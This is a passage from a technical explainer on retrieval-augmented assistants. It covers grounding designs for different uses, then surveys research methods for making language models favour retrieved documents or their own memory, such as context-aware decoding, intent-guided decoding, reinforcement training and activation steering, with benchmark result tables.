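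One assistant may need several of these designs. An employee might ask how many days of leave they have left and then how to add up a column in a spreadsheet. A strict rule to answer only from the documents suits the first question, but it would keep the assistant from answering the second if the documents don't cover spreadsheets. The designer could therefore have the software apply different rules to different kinds of questions.

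| Use | Suggested design | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private records | Strict grounding, tested with canary questions about invented customers or policies | The model cannot have learned most of these facts | A failed search leads to a refusal although the record exists |
| Law and medicine | Strict grounding with a check that the passages support each claim | Users must be able to trace an answer, and remembered rules may be out of date | The documents are themselves wrong or outdated, or a refusal delays urgent help |
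| General search | Documents first with a labelled addition, and a threshold for withholding doubtful answers | Models know many public facts that a search can miss | Readers ignore the label, or the remembered fact has changed |
| Tutoring | Course material for definitions and methods, labelled memory for further explanation | Students need examples that the textbook does not contain | An addition contradicts the course, and a beginner does not notice |

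## Can a model be made to favour documents or memory on request?

Telling a model to use only the documents works in some systems and fails in others. Anyone running an open model can also alter the scores it uses to pick each word, train it further, or change its hidden states while it answers. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on cases where a document conflicts with the model's memory.

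### Comparing scores with and without the documents

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced *context-aware decoding*. In their example, a document stated that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. The language model LLaMA still answered "Two" when asked how many times Argentina had won, partly because its training data was out of date.

A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Context-aware decoding calculates the scores with and without the document and exaggerates the difference by a weight α:

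adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with document − α × score without document

The table applies this to two words, with invented scores.

| | Score of "two" | Score of "three" | Probability of "three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% |
| With the document | 2.0 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Adjusted, α = 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 56% |
| Adjusted, α = 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 73% |
| Adjusted, α = −1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% |

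The document makes "three" more likely, but not enough to make it the most likely answer. A weight of 1 doubles the document's effect, which puts "three" first. A weight of −1 cancels the document's effect and restores the closed-book probabilities, so the same formula can favour either the document or memory.

With α = 1, LLaMA 30B gave the answer in the passage for 37.7% of questions with edited passages, up from 9.6%. Its accuracy on the original passages rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. Two FLAN-T5 models that had been trained on these questions lost 1.5 and 3.0 points on the original passages. All these models are old, and the method has to score every word twice.

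Context-aware decoding does not prevent a model from answering from memory when the document lacks the answer. Shi and colleagues note that a document that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged has no effect at any weight. Suppose a model is asked who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* and given a biography of Shakespeare that does not mention the play. If the biography leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the adjusted answer will still be "Shakespeare". If it makes his name more likely, the adjustment will strengthen the unsupported answer.

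Among later methods, *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) raises the scores of words that the document supports. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) uses small models to shift a large one, on the grounds that a large model's own scores often give too weak a signal to overcome its memory. A positive weight on this shift favours the context, and a negative weight favours memory.

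### When asking for the truth is not enough

In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) tested whether an instruction could protect a model from false documents. In their "truth mode", they warned the model that the context might mislead and told it to put factual correctness first. Without documents, Qwen2.5 14B correctly answered 92.8% of questions from CounterFact, a set of well-known facts with false alternatives. With a false document and the warning, it correctly answered only 36.0%.

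In strict mode, which told the model to follow the context, the model gave the document's false answer every time. Changing the wording of the instruction changed about a third of the answers, but most still followed the document.

Their remedy, *intent-guided decoding*, was published in August 2026. It compares the model's predictions under the user's full prompt, under a prompt to follow a short extract from the documents, and under three closed-book prompts. It then works in two stages:

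1. **Check for a stable memory.** The software returns the remembered answer at once if the closed-book answers largely agree and the closed-book prompts make it at least three times as likely as the document's answer (adjusted for length). The full prompt must also not favour the document's answer.
2. **Otherwise, correct word by word.** The software adjusts the probabilities under the full prompt:

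p_final ∝ p_user × (p_context / p_memory)^λ

A positive λ favours the documents and a negative one favours memory. The software sets λ to zero when the two sources predict nearly the same words. When they disagree with equal confidence, strict mode sets λ to 80% of its maximum strength towards the documents, and truth mode sets it to 40% towards memory. The software then reduces that strength if the favoured source looks unreliable.

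The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 14B. The first three rows use false documents. In those rows, the truth-mode columns count true answers, and the strict-mode columns count answers that match the document. The other rows use documents that support the right answer.

| Questions | No documents | Truth mode, prompt only | Truth mode, guided | Strict mode, prompt only | Strict mode, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
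| CounterFact | 92.8% | 36.0% | 89.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| NQ-Swap | 91.5% | 42.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% | 81.0% |
| ConflictBank | 61.2% | 12.0% | 55.4% | 84.4% | 89.2% |
| Natural Questions | 37.2% | 74.2% | 70.8% | 74.6% | 76.4% |
| TriviaQA | 65.6% | 90.2% | 85.6% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| SQuAD | 31.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 94.0% | 93.6% |

In truth mode, guidance raised accuracy by about 44 points on average when the documents were false and lowered it by about 5 when they were right. It would therefore raise overall accuracy only if more than about one question in ten came with a false document of this kind. Few ordinary collections contain that many, and the false documents in these tests often contradict facts the model has memorised, which makes the errors unusually easy to correct.

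The method also depends on the model's memory. Mistral 7B answered 73.0% of CounterFact questions correctly without documents, but only 47.8% with guidance and false documents. Raising the correction's maximum strength recovers more true answers but also loses more answers that the documents had right. Jin and colleagues call this trade-off a core limitation.

### Training a model to resist bad documents

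Training can teach a model to choose between documents and memory itself. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes Knowledgeable-R1, a reinforcement learning method that rewards an answer if it exactly matches the reference answer, whichever source it came from. Its training sets included ConFiQA, which pairs questions with true or false passages (mixed here in equal numbers), and HotpotQA, whose passages include distractors.

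Standard reinforcement learning has a problem with false passages. It scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers with a false passage in the prompt and all four repeat the falsehood. All the rewards are zero, so the model learns nothing. Knowledgeable-R1 also has the model answer without the passage and treats those answers as possible responses to the prompt with the passage. If three of these four answers are right, the average reward over all eight is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.3, so training makes the model more likely to give it even when the false passage is present. The method also cuts the penalty for wrong answers from memory by up to 99%, so that the model does not stop using its memory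 early in training.

*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method that trains a model without a reward. The model answers questions with retrieved passages while a stronger model criticises its answers and a third model decides when to end the exchange. The team sorts the resulting examples by whether memory, the passages or both support the reference answer, and discards those that neither supports. Training then makes right answers more likely and the wrong answers from these exchanges less likely. It also penalises ending an answer too early, because some models gave only the start of the right answer, such as "First" instead of "First Lady of the United States".

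The table shows how often Qwen2.5 7B gave the exact reference answer. The standard method trains the model with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, using only answers written with passages.

| Passages | Untrained, no passages | Untrained, with passages | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (multi-hop ConFiQA) | 27.7% | 65.7% | 77.6% | 75.1% | 90.9% |
| One false step (multi-hop ConFiQA) | 25.9% | 13.5% | 26.9% | 43.9% | 47.6% |
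| Irrelevant (pharmacy exam) | 64.5% | 62.2% | 66.5% | 67.6% | 69.1% |
| Partly relevant (HotpotQA) | 20.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 31.5% | 29.3% |
| Partly relevant (2WikiMultiHopQA) | 25.5% | 22.5% | 34.0% | 37.5% | 37.4% |
| Partly relevant (MuSiQue) | 4.4% | 6.4% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 12.4% |

Both methods helped most when a passage was false. Knowledgeable-R1 also helped the model use what it already knew when passages were distracting. With passages, the untrained model correctly answered only 48.8% of the HotpotQA questions it could answer from memory. GRPO raised this to 66.5% and Knowledgeable-R1 to 78.5%.

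Better use of existing memory cannot explain all of the improvement. When the passages contained one false step, Knowledgeable-R1 answered 43.9% of questions correctly, although the untrained model answered only 25.9% correctly without passages. About 21 of the 43.9 percentage points came from questions that the untrained model had got wrong without passages. Training may have made facts easier to recall, or the model may have combined the true steps in the passages with a remembered one, which would be bridging.

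Some of TRACE's lead comes from finishing answers rather than choosing the right source, because removing its protection against unfinished answers lowered its average ConFiQA score from 65.5% to 61.4%, while removing the debate lowered it only to 62.8%. TRACE was weaker on partly relevant passages, especially with Llama 3.1 8B, where it scored 31.2% on HotpotQA against 37.1% for Knowledgeable-R1. Huang and colleagues think such questions need more precise training in locating and combining evidence.

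Neither method lets the user choose whether the model relies on the passages or its memory. The trained model selects the source, and both methods count a correct answer from memory as a success in training when the passages don't provide one. That suits someone who mainly wants correct answers, but it works against strict grounding in the passages.

### Training towards the documents

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, compared nine ways of training Qwen2.5 1.5B. They tested each version on CounterFact facts that the original model knew, giving it a passage that contradicted each fact. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the passage, out of those that matched either the passage or memory.

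| Training | What it encouraged | Answers that followed the passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.8% |
| GRPO on HotpotQA | Overlap with the reference answer | 56.9% |
| GRPO on false passages | The passage's answer | 56.6% |
| Worked examples without conflicts | The reference answer | 58.3% |
| Worked examples, 78% with conflicts | The passage's answer in conflicts | 62.0% |
| Preference training (DPO) on ConFiQA | The passage's answer over the remembered one | 64.6% |

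Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. On ConFiQA, which supplied the 4,500 training pairs, DPO raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 58.6% to 96.4%. The much smaller gain on CounterFact suggests that a good part of the improvement applies only to questions like those in training.

Training the model with GRPO on HotpotQA raised its F1 score on that dataset from 44.2 to 56.3 but hardly changed whether it followed the passage or its memory when the two conflicted. This may be because ordinary questions seldom force a choice between them, but directly rewarding the model for giving the passage's false answer did not help either. Gupta and Gupta suspected that the model gave that answer too rarely to learn from it, so they first trained it on worked examples, but GRPO then added only 0.1 points.

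Training with a different reward can make a model follow the documents more closely. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) has a model judge whether the context supports an answer, "regardless of whether it seems factually correct". Qwen3 4B was trained on unrelated questions with this reward and one for accuracy. It then followed false contexts more faithfully than when trained for accuracy alone, though its average accuracy was slightly lower. *GRACE* (2026) tests whether each step of a model's reasoning follows from the context. Rewarding only answers lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps raised both faithfulness and answer scores.

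On the ordinary multi-hop questions in HotpotQA, DPO hardly changed F1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, but lowered it by 3.0 points for Qwen2.5 3B and by 9.5 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

### Steering between copying and recall

Another method leaves the weights alone and adds a vector v to the model's hidden state h as it processes the prompt:

h′ = h + αv

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (*To Copy or Not to Copy*, 2026) built such a vector from pairs of relevant and irrelevant sentences. In one pair, the relevant sentence falsely places Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, in the Americas, and the irrelevant one mentions the Americas only as a source of heirloom seeds. The researchers averaged the hidden states for each kind of sentence over thousands of examples, then subtracted the relevant average from the irrelevant one. Adding the resulting vector should make the model treat a relevant sentence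 as irrelevant, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

Copying was easier to induce than recall in three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. A vector strength of −3 was enough to induce copying with little loss of fluency, whether the vector was applied at the false answer, the subject of the question or the last token. Restoring a remembered answer took a strength of +30, worked only at the tokens of the false answer, and made the text noticeably less fluent. At that position, the vector reduced the model's later attention to the false answer and increased its attention to the subject of the question.

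Inducing copying was the "easier" direction, but it succeeded less often. At the best layer, steering Gemma 2 2B on one dataset induced copying in 34% of cases and restored the remembered answer in 66%. The two tests used different contexts, however. To induce copying, Farahani and colleagues used vague sentences that mentioned a wrong answer without connecting it to the question, so each success was a wrong answer taken from an irrelevant sentence. The prompt also forbade the model to say that it didn't know. This is a risk for strict grounding, because pushing a model towards documents that lack the answer can make it copy something irrelevant instead of abstaining.

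Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, tested steering four larger models towards either memory or the passage. They averaged the hidden states for questions asked alone and for the same questions with a false passage, subtracted the second average from the first, and then added or subtracted the resulting vector at one layer and one token. On NQ-Swap, steering towards memory raised the share of remembered answers from 33.7% to 56.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 32.8% to 80.9% for Gemma 2 9B. Steering towards the passage raised the share of passage-based answers from 49.4% to 55.5% for Llama and from 52.6% to 65.4% for Gemma.

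Steering did not change some answers. When a passage placed George V Coast in Africa, even strong steering towards memory did not make the model answer "Antarctica". The gains were also small on CRAG, a benchmark with realistic retrieved pages that can be outdated or only partly relevant. Steering towards the context raised scores there by 1.1 to 2.5 points, compared with 5 to 20 points on a benchmark of deliberately false passages.

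### Is there a reliable switch?

The table compares the main methods by whether they let one model favour either documents or memory on request, and by how much they reduce performance when no false document is present.

| Method | Both directions with one model? | Change on questions without a false document |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | Possible in principle, but tested only towards documents | −3.0 to −1.5 points for FLAN-T5, gains for the other models |
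| Intent-guided decoding | Yes, by choosing a mode | −7.2 to −0.6 points in truth mode, −3.4 to +1.8 in strict mode |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | No | −4.3 to +0.9 points with correct passages, compared with GRPO |
| TRACE | No | Gains with correct passages |
| DPO towards documents | No | −9.5 to +0.2 F1 points on HotpotQA |
| Steering by Lou and colleagues | Yes, by changing a sign | −19.2 to −2.0 points towards memory, −14.5 to −8.3 towards documents |

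Intent-guided decoding on Qwen2.5 14B comes closest to switching a model between documents and memory on request. When the documents were false, the model gave the document's answer to 81–100% of questions in strict mode and the true answer to 55–89% in truth mode. This control is useful but not fully reliable, and the weaker results for Mistral show that the method does not work as well on every model.

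Steering a model towards memory can lower its accuracy even on questions it can answer from memory. Lou and colleagues tested Llama on questions it had answered correctly without any passage, and on one dataset the steering reduced accuracy from 100% to 80.8%. The steering vector must therefore disturb something besides the choice of source. In their comparison with eight earlier methods, none was best for every model and direction.

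A trained model can still be steered. When Gupta and Gupta subtracted a vector calculated before training, their DPO model followed the passage in 42.5% of cases, compared with 70.1% for a random vector of the same size. But the share of answers that matched neither source also rose, from 27% to 41%. Adding the vector to the model before DPO produced about 35% of DPO's gain and passed their checks for side effects.

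As with probes, outsiders cannot use steering on closed products. They usually can't use the decoding methods either, because these require the model's scores for every possible next word.
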